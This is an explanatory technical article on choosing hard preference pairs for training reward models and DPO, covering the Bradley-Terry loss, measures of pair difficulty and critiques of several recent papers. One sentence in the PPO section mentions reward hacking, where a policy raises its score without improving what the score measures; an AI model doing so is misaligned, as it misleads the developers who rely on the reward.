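# Choosing hard training examples for reward and preference models

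## How reward models learn from pairs, and what makes a pair hard

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to score how good the response is. AI developers train reward models on preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". They then use the model's scores to train language models on qualities that nobody can write a formula for, such as clarity or tact. Public collections of preference pairs are large (one of them, SHP, has 385,000), and some pairs may not improve the reward model enough to justify the computing time needed to train on them.

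Researchers disagree about which pairs to train on, and especially about hard pairs, roughly those that a model ranks wrongly or only just ranks correctly. Some want more of them in training, while others want to leave out the hardest ones or hold them back until later. The disagreement is difficult to follow without knowing how a model learns from a pair. Researchers also define "hard" in several ways, and the same pair can be among the hardest under one definition and among the easiest under another.

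### Where preference pairs come from

In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from feedback, Lambert explains that developers collect comparisons because people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. The labels often also record how strong the preference is. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no tie, so labellers had to prefer one answer. Nearly everyone then reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. As a result, a pair that the labeller found obvious looks the same in the training data as one they almost called a tie, and anyone who wants to tell them apart again usually has to use a model.

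Some pairs don't need a labeller. In mathematics, a correct solution is preferred to an incorrect one. For instruction following, a developer can prompt a model once with a constraint ("respond in all lowercase") and once without it, then use a few lines of code to check which response obeys.

Human labels are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using trained labellers who agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A method that selects pairs the model gets wrong will therefore also select pairs whose labels were nearly random. The labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so one prompt yielded between 6 and 36 heavily overlapping pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single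 pass, so they had to keep all the pairs from one prompt together in the same training step.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The standard way of turning comparisons into scores dates from 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the training loss from it. Give every item a positive strength p, and suppose that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) gives

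P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters; adding 10 to all of them changes nothing. For a preference pair that difference is the reward gap, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Training looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, which comes to the same thing as minimising the average over all pairs of

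loss = −log σ(reward gap)

In practice, a reward model is a language model with a small added linear layer, which reads the model's internal state at the last token of the response and returns the score. Developers usually train it for one pass through the data, because more passes tend to cause overfitting.

### From scores to a trained policy

The policy is the language model that the scores are meant to improve. In the InstructGPT recipe, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets how strongly the difference is penalised.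 The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and so limits reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is

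π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

with x the prompt, y the response, and Z(x) whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

and the Bradley-Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains of r is the implicit reward: β times the log-ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Putting the implicit reward gap into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss, which trains the language model directly on pairs.

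Lambert points out that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers that of the rejected one more. Anyone who uses the implicit gap to judge pairs therefore can't take a widening gap as proof that the model has become more likely to write the chosen response.

### How strongly each pair pulls

If Δ is the reward gap under the model being trained, the loss is log(1 + e^−Δ), and its derivative with respect to Δ is −e^−Δ / (1 + e^−Δ), which equals −σ(−Δ). By the chain rule, a pair changes the parameters in proportion to σ(−Δ) times the gradient of Δ with respect to the parameters. σ(−Δ) is the probability the model currently assigns to the rejected answer being the better one.

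| Reward gap under the model in training | Probability of the label, σ(Δ) | Loss | Gradient weight, σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A badly misranked pair thus gets about 20 times the weight of a well-ranked one (exactly e³), so the loss already favours hard pairs before any selection method is applied. The weight nearly doubles as the gap falls from 0 to −3, but below that it can rise by only another 5%. The loss therefore sharply reduces the weight of learned pairs but gives nearly the same weight to badly misranked pairs and even worse ones. A mislabelled pair keeps its weight as long as the model ranks the two responses correctly.

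DPO has the same factor, computed from the implicit reward gap and multiplied by β. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the factor, the language model could degenerate, which suggests that the built-in emphasis on misranked pairs helps prevent this.

The figure of 20 holds only if everything else is equal. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) examines the other factor, the gradient of the gap, for explicit reward models. It shows that the size of this gradient is bounded by the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. If the responses are nearly identical, such as two programs that differ by one wrong line, their gradients almost cancel and the update is weak even when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The bound relies on a smoothness assumption for most of the network and is exact only at the final scoring layer, but in the paper's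 measurements, gradient size also rose with representation distance among pairs with nearly the same gap. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.

Xie and colleagues then divided each pair's loss by the pair's distance, measured relative to a running average. With a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 80,000 pairs, accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose from 75.4% to 80.7%. Accuracy on the benchmark's "Chat-Hard" category fell by half a point, so the correction helps with pairs that are close together but not with hard pairs in general. The experiments used only two small base models, but the result suggests that ordinary training does not automatically concentrate on the subtle cases.

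### Measures of difficulty

The quickest way to measure a pair's difficulty is to score both responses with an existing external reward model and subtract the rejected response's score from the preferred one's. A small or negative reward gap marks the pair as hard. This measure has the same biases as the reward model. It also depends on the scale of that model's scores, so a model whose scores are spread twice as widely produces gaps twice as wide, and a threshold tuned on one model may not suit another.

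A second measure is the implicit reward gap. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) calculates it using a language model that has had preference training and its checkpoint from before that training. Neither is typically the model that is then trained on the selected pairs. Each response's implicit reward is β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the two models, and the gap is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so length can inflate the gap, though the paper reports that the method still works without a length correction. The method ranks pairs by signed gap, lowest first, so pairs in which the rejected response has the higher reward come first. The paper's theoretical argument does not cover these pairs. It sets negative gaps aside as undesirable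 and places the maximum gradient weight at a gap of zero, but the weight keeps increasing as the gap falls below zero. The gap also cannot show whether such a pair is a valuable correction or a labelling error.

Held-out loss measures how well a model trained on other pairs from the same dataset predicts the label of a given pair. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split the training set at random into halves, train a model by DPO on each half, and compute each model's loss on the half it has not seen. They do this three times, which produces six models and three losses per pair, and average the three losses. For any single model, held-out loss is −log σ of the implicit reward gap, so the loss and the gap would rank pairs identically. The method differs from that of Qi and colleagues mainly in which models score the pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues train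 theirs on the same dataset and from the same starting model as the final training run, while Qi and colleagues use an existing trained model from elsewhere.

Gao and colleagues also record when a model learns a pair, defined as the earliest training step after which the implicit reward gap stays above 0.4, which corresponds to giving the label a probability of about 60%. They compute this step only on pairs outside the training data, so that the order of presentation does not affect the result. This requires an evaluation after every update, which takes a lot of compute. Across 40 runs with four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, the models learned 300 test pairs in a fairly consistent order, and for each model the correlation between the average learned step and the average held-out loss was 0.92 or 0.93. This justifies using held-out loss, which takes less compute, in place of the learned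 step. It does not show that an external reward model would give similar results, because both measures come from the implicit rewards of models trained by DPO.

Disagreement between models is the spread of the gaps when several models score the same pair, or the share of models that rank the pair against its label. Suppose two models both give a gap of −1, and another two give +3 and −5. The average is −1 in both cases, so it doesn't show that the first two models make the same mistake while the other two disagree about which response is better. The three losses that Gao and colleagues compute for each pair would give a rough measure of disagreement without extra computation, but their method keeps only the mean.

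### One pair under two measures

In an invented pair, the prompt is "A train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" The chosen response is the correct answer, "16:25". The rejected response is a friendly paragraph that works through the addition in steps but makes a mistake and gives 16:15.

An external reward model biased towards fuller answers might score the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 2.0. The gap is −0.8, so the pair is hard by this measure.

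The held-out loss comes from a model trained by DPO on the other half of the dataset, which contains many arithmetic pairs in which the correct answer was preferred. Suppose training raised the log-probability of the chosen response from −12 to −8 and lowered that of the rejected response from −40 to −56. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and −1.6, so the implicit gap is 2.0. The loss is then 0.13, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss, so the pair is easy by this measure.

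Both numbers are correct. The gap is negative because the outside reward model is biased, and the loss is low because the rest of the dataset makes this label predictable. The pair is useful for repairing the outside reward model, but the DPO model has little left to learn from it, since the pair's gradient weight is already down to 0.12. Studies that use different measures of difficulty have reached opposite conclusions about whether hard pairs help.

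### Filtering, reweighting, ordering and generating

Whatever the selection signal (the quantity used to judge pairs), a developer can act on it in four ways.

Filtering can remove either the easy pairs or the hard ones. Qi and colleagues remove the easy ones, keeping roughly the tenth of a dataset with the smallest implicit reward gaps, and train both explicit reward models and DPO models on that subset. Gao and colleagues, working with DPO, remove the hardest pairs, which they identify by their high held-out loss.

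Reweighting keeps every pair but multiplies its loss by a weight, as Xie and colleagues do using representation distance. Filtering is the extreme case, where every weight is 0 or 1.

Ordering determines when the model trains on each pair. A curriculum usually runs from easy to hard, and Gao and colleagues use that order for the pairs that pass their filter.

Developers can also generate new pairs instead of choosing among existing ones. Lambert describes online versions of DPO that sample fresh responses from the current model during training, and a variant that uses a reward model to label them. Generated pairs are not necessarily hard. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, the developers took the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, aiming for contrast between the two.

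Any of these can be static or adaptive. Static selection computes the signal once, before training, as Qi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues do. Qi and colleagues count it as an advantage that others can reuse the selected subset for different models. But the selection can become outdated, because a pair that was hard at the start may be trivial a few hundred steps later. Adaptive selection recomputes the signal from the model's current state, which takes extra computation in many schemes and relies on the estimates of a half-trained model. The gradient weight σ(−Δ) is adaptive and requires no extra computation.

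### History: hard examples before preference data

The two main intuitions about hard examples conflict, and both are older than preference training. In the 1990s, researchers building face detectors trained a detector, ran it on pictures without faces, added its false alarms to the training set as negatives, and repeated the process. This became known as hard negative mining. In 2016, Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick made the selection part of each training step with online hard example mining, which computes the loss on all candidate regions of an image and updates the model only from those with the highest loss.

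Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced for object detection in 2017, replaces that cut-off with a smooth weight. It multiplies the usual log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, the loss on an example at p = 0.9 is reduced to a hundredth of its original value. The equivalent factor for a preference pair would be σ(−Δ)^γ. With γ = 2, it would multiply the ratio of the loss at a gap of −3 to the loss at a gap of 3 by about 400.

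Curriculum learning instead starts with easy examples, an order that Bengio and colleagues argued in 2009 helps networks learn better, as it does pupils. A year later, Kumar, Packer and Koller proposed self-paced learning, which uses the model's own loss to set the curriculum. Training begins with examples whose loss is below a threshold, and the threshold rises until all examples are included. Early in training, self-paced learning therefore postpones the high-loss examples that hard example mining would prioritize.

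Language researchers have also mined hard negatives. In *Learning Dense Representations for Entity Retrieval*, Gillick, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019) trained a model to link a phrase, such as "Costa" in a football report, to the right one of 5.7 million Wikipedia entries. Random wrong entries made poor negatives because matching the name was enough to reject them. So the team used the current model to retrieve the ten nearest entries for each phrase, added every entry that ranked above the correct one as a new negative, resumed training, and repeated the process. They kept random negatives in the mix so that the model would still handle ordinary cases.

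They stress that this works because each phrase has exactly one correct entry. In paraphrasing or image captioning, a high-scoring "negative" may be a good answer that nobody labelled as correct. Preference pairs are closer to captioning, because two responses to one prompt can both deserve a high score. Labellers also agree about 73% of the time, so they will sometimes have marked the better response as rejected.

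## The case for training on hard pairs

Easy pairs add little to training because the Bradley-Terry loss gives them very little weight, but the developer still has to run both responses through the model and compute the update, which takes as long as for any other pair. A developer who could tell in advance which pairs the model would find easy could skip most of them with little effect on the trained model.

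### Gradients, information and curvature

Qi and colleagues, who select pairs with small implicit reward gaps, also argue that labels on these pairs are expected to provide the most information. If the model gives the label a probability p, the entropy of its prediction is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, where the reward gap is zero. The expected information falls as the gap widens, and is close to zero when the model can already predict the label.

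*MARS* (Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon, 2026) argues instead from the curvature of the loss. The second derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the gap is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which is also largest when the gap is zero. Where curvature is high, the loss rises quickly as the parameters move away from their best values, so the data determine those values more precisely. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since a game between two evenly matched players gives more information about their relative strength than a game between a grandmaster and a beginner.

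| Reward gap under the model in training | Gradient weight | Entropy of the prediction, in bits | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.045 |

Entropy, curvature and gradient weight are all higher for a pair with a gap of 0 than for one with a gap of 3. At a gap of −3, entropy and curvature are the same as at 3, because swapping "chosen" and "rejected" doesn't change them. The gradient weight does depend on the label, and is highest when the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. "Train on hard pairs" can therefore mean training on near-ties or on the model's worst mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues rank pairs by the absolute gap and so favour near-ties, while Qi and colleagues rank by the signed gap, which puts the worst mistakes first.

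Another argument comes from contrastive learning, where hard negatives have long been used. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, reason that a model that can tell the best response from the one closest to it will easily reject lower-ranked responses. They measure closeness by reward because they consider it impractical to get good sentence embeddings from a model that generates one token at a time.

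### Keeping the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps

Qi and colleagues compute every pair's implicit reward gap, sort the pairs by gap, and keep the 10% with the lowest gaps. Computing the gaps takes four forward passes per pair (two responses, each under two models). In the main experiments, both scoring models are versions of Llama-3-8B.

They tried this on four datasets. SHP has human preferences, while Skywork (77,000), UltraFeedback (61,000) and RLHFlow (100,000) have synthetic ones. They trained an explicit reward model from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on each selected tenth of the data and measured the model's accuracy on RewardBench.

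| Dataset | Total, smallest-gap 10% | Total, random 10% | Total, all pairs | Reasoning, smallest-gap 10% | Reasoning, random 10% | Reasoning, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.706 | 0.688 | 0.701 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.562 |
| Skywork | 0.759 | 0.719 | 0.781 | 0.614 | 0.634 | 0.835 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.733 | 0.702 | 0.739 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.706 |
| RLHFlow | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.756 | 0.699 | 0.756 | 0.772 |

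The selected tenth of the data beats a random tenth on all four totals, by one to four points. This is the fairest test of the method because both subsets are the same size. The selected tenth beats the full dataset only on SHP, but it comes within a point on UltraFeedback and RLHFlow.

The totals don't show that the selected tenth does worse on reasoning than a random tenth on three of the four datasets. On Skywork, the selected tenth scores 0.61 on reasoning, compared with 0.63 for the random tenth and 0.84 for the full data, so most of the loss comes from using less data, and choosing hard pairs recovered none of it. On Skywork's Chat-Hard score, however, the selected tenth does best, with 0.78 against 0.64 for the random tenth and 0.69 for the full data. The reasoning loss may occur because the scoring models had already learned to separate right answers from wrong ones by a wide margin.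 The method would then discard those pairs as easy, even though a new 2-billion-parameter reward model still needs them.

Qi and colleagues write that their method beats full-data training "in over 67.5% of cases", but their tables don't support this for reward models. The method wins in 11 of the 20 reward-model rows (55%), or 10 of 16 (62.5%) if the totals are excluded, so the published figure may be a typo for 62.5%. Adding the DPO results to those 16 rows would give 71%, but the paper repeats the 67.5% figure when discussing reward models alone.

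The paper calls its totals averages, but they don't match the plain averages of the four category scores. With plain averages, the selected tenth would beat the full data on three datasets and lose only on Skywork, which is a better result for the method than the paper reports. Given this discrepancy, differences of half a point are weak evidence.

For DPO, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model, here GPT-4o, compares the model's responses to a set of instructions with a baseline's. They report two win rates per dataset, one corrected for length. The selected tenth beat the full data on seven of the eight win rates. But a random tenth also beat the full data on four of the eight, so beating the full data is not a demanding test in this set-up, and the comparison with random selection is again more informative. The selected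 tenth beat the random tenth on all eight, by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. The tables have no error bars.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the method works better with DPO because the signal and the training objective are then the same kind of quantity. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in model, size and benchmark.

One competing selection method, Gao and colleagues' SDPO, drops the hardest pairs. It scored lower on every total and every win rate, though the totals on RLHFlow differ by only a tenth of a point. It isn't clear that the comparison tested SDPO as its inventors use it, so the result is uncertain evidence against dropping hard pairs. Qi and colleagues describe SDPO as preferring pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues select by held-out loss. The best total on RLHFlow, 0.761, came from ZIP, which ignores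 preferences and picks text that compresses poorly.

Some follow-up experiments are reassuring. Replacing the scoring models with a Gemma 2 pair or a Tulu 3 pair changed the Skywork total by about one point. Correcting the gaps for response length lowered the total from 0.759 to 0.742, and choosing the longest pairs did much worse than choosing by gap. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, which people labeled, the selected tenth scored 0.705, compared with 0.680 for a random tenth and 0.711 for the full dataset.

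The experiment on subset size gives more reason for doubt. On SHP, keeping 15% of the pairs gave the best total (0.711), and keeping only the hardest 5% gave the worst by far (0.628). A shortage of data seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and the selected tenth of Skywork gave 0.759 with less than half as many. However, the datasets differ, and the experiment has no random 5% for comparison. The hardest pairs may be less useful than slightly easier ones.

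Selecting pairs from Skywork and running DPO on them took 83 minutes in total, against 126 minutes for DPO on the full data. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, training on the selected tenth took only about 13 of those 83 minutes, and scoring the pairs took nearly all the rest. A developer who reuses the subset to train several models would therefore save far more time than the 34% that Qi and colleagues report.

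### Drawing hard negatives from many responses

A developer with many responses to each prompt can keep every prompt and choose which rejected response to train on. Zou and colleagues do this with Hard Preference Sampling (HPS). Like DPO, HPS trains a language model through its implicit rewards and produces no separate reward model.

They developed it in response to the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. Its loss trains the model to pick the best response out of all of them, then the best of the remainder, and so on down the list. Zou and colleagues object that when a prompt has one good response and several harmful ones, every step after the first teaches the model to prefer something mildly harmful to something worse. HPS keeps only the first step. If r₁ is the implicit reward of the preferred response and the sum runs over the N rejected ones, the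 loss is

loss = −log [ e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + Σ e^(r_i)) ]

This still treats all rejected responses alike. The sum is N times the average of e^(r_i), and HPS replaces that plain average with one tilted towards hard negatives. Ideally, the rejected responses would come from a distribution proportional to p(y) · e^(r*(y)), where p is the distribution they actually come from and r* is the true reward. Nobody can sample from it, because nobody knows r*. Importance sampling gets around the first half of the problem: it takes responses drawn from p and multiplies each one's term by the ratio of the two distributions. For the second half, Zou and colleagues substitute a score s from an existing reward model, with a parameter γ to control how sharp the tilt is. The weight of rejected response i is then

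q_i = e^(γ s_i) / Σ_j e^(γ s_j)

Three rejected responses with scores of 2, 1 and −1 get weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 when γ = 1. When γ = 5, the top-scoring response gets 0.99. A hard negative is a response that an outside reward model scores highly, so the method inherits that model's errors and may train against a good response that was labeled as rejected.

Computing the implicit rewards of a hundred responses at every step would take a lot of compute, so the practical version draws one rejected response per prompt, with probability q_i. Fine-tuning took 64 hours, compared with 63 for ordinary pairwise training and 168 for Plackett-Luce. These times presumably exclude generating and scoring the extra responses.

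With a single draw, the loss looks very much like DPO's. Putting one response in place of the weighted average, and keeping the factor N in front of it, gives

loss = −log σ(reward gap − log N)

which is the Bradley-Terry loss with a handicap. Zou and colleagues generated 100 responses per prompt, so the handicap would be about 4.6, and a pair with a gap of zero would have a gradient weight of 0.99 instead of 0.50. That alone would widen the gaps, even if the draw were random. The exact size of the effect depends on the implementation, because the paper's final formula also puts the weight q inside the average.

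The claim that HPS is sample-efficient rests on a theorem that gives an upper bound on the distance between the learned and ideal parameters. With m prompts and n responses to each, the bound is proportional to n/√m for HPS and n²/√m for Plackett-Luce, so to reach the same bound, HPS needs a number of prompts that grows with n² and Plackett-Luce one that grows with n⁴. But these are worst-case bounds, and proving that HPS is better would require a lower bound on the error of Plackett-Luce. The theorem also compares HPS only with Plackett-Luce, not with DPO on pairs, and the advantage in n disappears when n = 2. Since γ does not appear in the bound, the improvement seems to come from no longer ranking the rejected responses against each other, not from emphasising the hard ones.

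Hard negatives do matter in two further theorems. In the first, the HPS loss approaches the loss under the hardest possible choice of rejected responses as γ grows without limit. In the second, minimising the loss under that hardest choice, with a very large number of responses, maximises the gap between the preferred response and the highest-scoring alternative. That alternative is the response that the model in training scores highest, while q favours the one that the outside reward model scores highest, and these may be different responses.

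Zou and colleagues tested HPS on a Llama-3-8B model using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety. The pairwise baseline uses the most and least preferred responses, so it trains on roughly the easiest negative available. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' responses. The gaps below are differences in log-ratio, without the factor β.

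| Training | HH-RLHF, response score | HH-RLHF, gap | PKU-SafeRLHF, response score | PKU-SafeRLHF, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.425 | n/a | 0.406 | n/a |
| DPO with Plackett-Luce | 0.430 | −0.80 | 0.412 | −6.85 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.431 | 0.35 | 0.417 | −5.44 |
| DPO with HPS | 0.430 | 2.72 | 0.407 | −5.36 |

On HH-RLHF, HPS widened the gap a great deal but did not change the response scores. It barely changed the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the response score was lower than with ordinary DPO. All the gaps on PKU-SafeRLHF are negative, so models trained on it still favoured the rejected response on average. With four other training objectives, HPS also widened the gap on HH-RLHF compared with pairwise training, but by less than one point each time. The result was more favourable when the team trained on HH-RLHF and tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the gap was 5.7 with HPS and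 1.3 with ordinary DPO.

A wider implicit gap doesn't imply fewer harmful responses, though Zou and colleagues interpret it that way. The gap can widen while the probability of both responses falls, and it only compares the two responses in the test pair, not the responses the model generates on its own. The HPS loss also directly optimises something very close to this gap.

Direct comparisons of the responses are better evidence, and they mostly favour HPS. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, HPS won 59% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 14% on HH-RLHF, and won 56% and lost 11% on PKU-SafeRLHF, with the rest ties. Twenty people also rated responses to 30 prompts on a five-point scale, giving HPS an average of 3.93 and ordinary DPO 3.82. HPS's clear lead in the Qwen comparisons is hard to reconcile with the reward model's scores, which are equal for the two methods on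 one dataset and lower for HPS on the other.

Even if HPS is better, the experiments don't show that hard negatives are the reason. In the main experiments γ rises from −5 to 5 during training. When γ is negative the weights reverse, and in the example above nearly all the weight goes to the response that scores −1. So for roughly the first half of training HPS concentrates on the easiest rejected responses, and only later on the hardest. This makes it as much a curriculum as a method of hard sampling. The main comparison also lacks a version that draws rejected responses at random under the same loss, which would separate the effect of the selection from that of the handicap.

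### Generating more data around near-ties

There may be too few hard pairs to train on them alone. Some researchers create more by searching for responses that fool the reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead paraphrase existing pairs. In their method, MARS, they train an explicit reward model and choose again in each epoch which pairs to paraphrase most.

At the start of each epoch, MARS scores all the original pairs with the current reward model. It then divides a fixed budget of paraphrases among the pairs in proportion to e^(−τ|Δ|), where |Δ| is the absolute reward gap and τ controls how strongly the method favours near-ties. A paraphrasing model rewrites the chosen and rejected responses, and MARS combines every version of one with every version of the other. A pair with two paraphrases on each side becomes nine pairs, while a pair with none stays as one. The reward model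 then trains on the enlarged dataset. Each new pair keeps the original's label, so if the labeller made a mistake on a near-tie, MARS can copy that mistake several times.

The experiments used a budget of 2,000 paraphrases for 1,000 training pairs and set τ to 0.1, which favors near-ties only weakly. A pair with a gap of 5 still gets 61% as many paraphrases as a pair with a gap of zero, and a pair with a gap of 23 gets 10% as many. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that confident pairs receive "little or no augmentation", but with these settings that is true only if the reward model's scores are spread over a very wide range.

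The MARS team trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small text encoder, as a reward model on each of three datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF). MARS had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs for all three. They then used the reward models to train two language models of about a billion parameters each with PPO-style reinforcement learning, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the responses.

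| Language model | Dataset | MARS against uniform paraphrasing | MARS against West-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | HH-RLHF | 51 to 49 | 52 to 48 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 58 to 42 | 54 to 46 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | UltraFeedback | 51 to 49 | 55 to 45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | HH-RLHF | 52 to 48 | 62 to 38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 53 to 47 | 52 to 48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | UltraFeedback | 52 to 48 | 54 to 46 |

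Uniform paraphrasing spreads the same kind of paraphrases evenly over all pairs, so comparing MARS with it isolates the effect of where the paraphrases go. MARS won all six comparisons, but five of the wins were by 53 to 47 or less. With τ = 0.1, the two methods may not have differed much. West-of-N, which Pace and colleagues proposed in 2024, favors easy pairs instead. It generates several responses to a prompt and pairs the reward model's highest-scoring response with its lowest-scoring one, which produces pairs with confident labels. MARS beat West-of-N by more, but West-of-N also uses newly written responses instead of paraphrases, so the gap isn't due only to the choice of hard pairs over easy ones.

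Bhattacharjee and colleagues support the method with a theorem about curvature. It concerns a linear reward model on fixed features and a mixture of original and added pairs, with the original pairs making up a fraction α. If every added pair has an absolute gap of at most γ_aug and every original pair has one of at least γ_org, which is larger, then the average curvature of the mixture is at least

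α + (1 − α) · β · c(γ_aug) / c(γ_org)

times that of the original data, in every direction of parameter space. Here c(Δ) is the curvature σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), and β (unrelated to the β in DPO) measures how well the added pairs cover the features of the original ones. With γ_org = 3, γ_aug = 1 and β = 1, the ratio of curvatures is about 4.4, so a half-and-half mixture would have at least 2.7 times the curvature of the original data. If the paraphrases cover the features poorly and β is below 0.23, the guaranteed gain disappears.

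The assumption about the gaps contradicts the method, as the MARS paper acknowledges. MARS finds near-ties among the original pairs and paraphrases those, so the original data can't consist only of pairs with large gaps. The paper also checks the theory on 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs, sorted into five groups by absolute gap. The groups with the smallest gaps had the highest mean curvature weight, but this follows from the definition of the weight as a decreasing function of the absolute gap. The same groups also had more curvature in their weakest direction, which is more informative because it depends on the features as well. Neither result tests whether the labels on near-ties are correct, and extra curvature around a wrong label only increases confidence in the wrong parameters.

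The revised version, *MARS* (2026), still prioritizes pairs with small gaps, but now adds a second step that uses semantic distance to increase the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. This change fits Xie and colleagues' finding that nearly identical responses produce weak updates. Its abstract also reports improvements on RewardBench and AlpacaEval.

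## The case for leaving out the hardest pairs

The arguments for hard pairs hold only if the model can learn from those pairs. If judging which response is better takes a long calculation, or a language the model barely knows, training on that pair probably won't teach the missing skill. The model can still lower its loss by memorising the label or picking up on an incidental difference in style, but this changes parameters it uses to judge other pairs. In that case, leaving the pair out would improve the model even if the label is correct.

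The Bradley-Terry loss can make the problem worse, because it gives the most weight to pairs that stay misranked. Suppose that late in training the model gives 90% of the pairs a reward gap of 3 and the other 10% a gap of −3. Their gradient weights are 0.05 and 0.95, so the misranked 10% contribute about 69% of the total weight. If the model can't learn those pairs, most of the gradient weight goes to data that can't help it.

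### Training on the easier half

Gao and colleagues tested the idea with DPO, ranking pairs by held-out loss. They used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Mistral, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2) and two datasets, UltraFeedback and Argilla-7k, which is much smaller and has cleaner labels. They trained each model three ways: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easier pairs in random order. The easier pairs were the half of UltraFeedback, or the 60% of Argilla-7k, with the lowest held-out loss.

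With both datasets, all four models did better when trained on the easier pairs. On UltraFeedback, training on the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models. The easier pairs worked about equally well whether sorted or shuffled, so most of the benefit came from the filtering, not the order.

If anything, the comparison put filtering at a disadvantage, because the team tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO in random order and reused it for the other two versions. They also tested checkpoints throughout each run. A random-order run that is halfway through has seen a random half of the data, so it is less likely that the filtered models won just because they trained for fewer steps.

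Gao and colleagues then looked for other explanations. In case the model was forgetting the easy pairs once it moved on to the hard ones, they mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch, but performance still fell. Raising or lowering the learning rate neither removed nor delayed the drop, and flipping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help either. These checks all used Mistral and Argilla-7k, where the drop was smaller than on UltraFeedback, so they are weaker evidence about the larger drop.

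None of this shows how the hard pairs harm training. The concentration of gradient weight described above may not be the cause, because these experiments used a β of 0.01. At that value, a gap of 3 requires the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by 300, so the gradient weights were probably much closer together than 0.05 and 0.95.

### What the hardest pairs look like

Gao and colleagues print nine pairs from Argilla-7k. In the three with the lowest held-out loss, the chosen response is short and sensible, while the rejected one is written in the voice of an excitable child. A model could rank these pairs correctly from style alone.

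Three more pairs come from around the 60% mark, where performance begins to decline. In one, the task is to add a 15-digit number and an 8-digit one, and in another it is to translate from Japanese into Filipino. The labels on all three are correct, but a 7-billion-parameter model plausibly lacks the skills to work out why.

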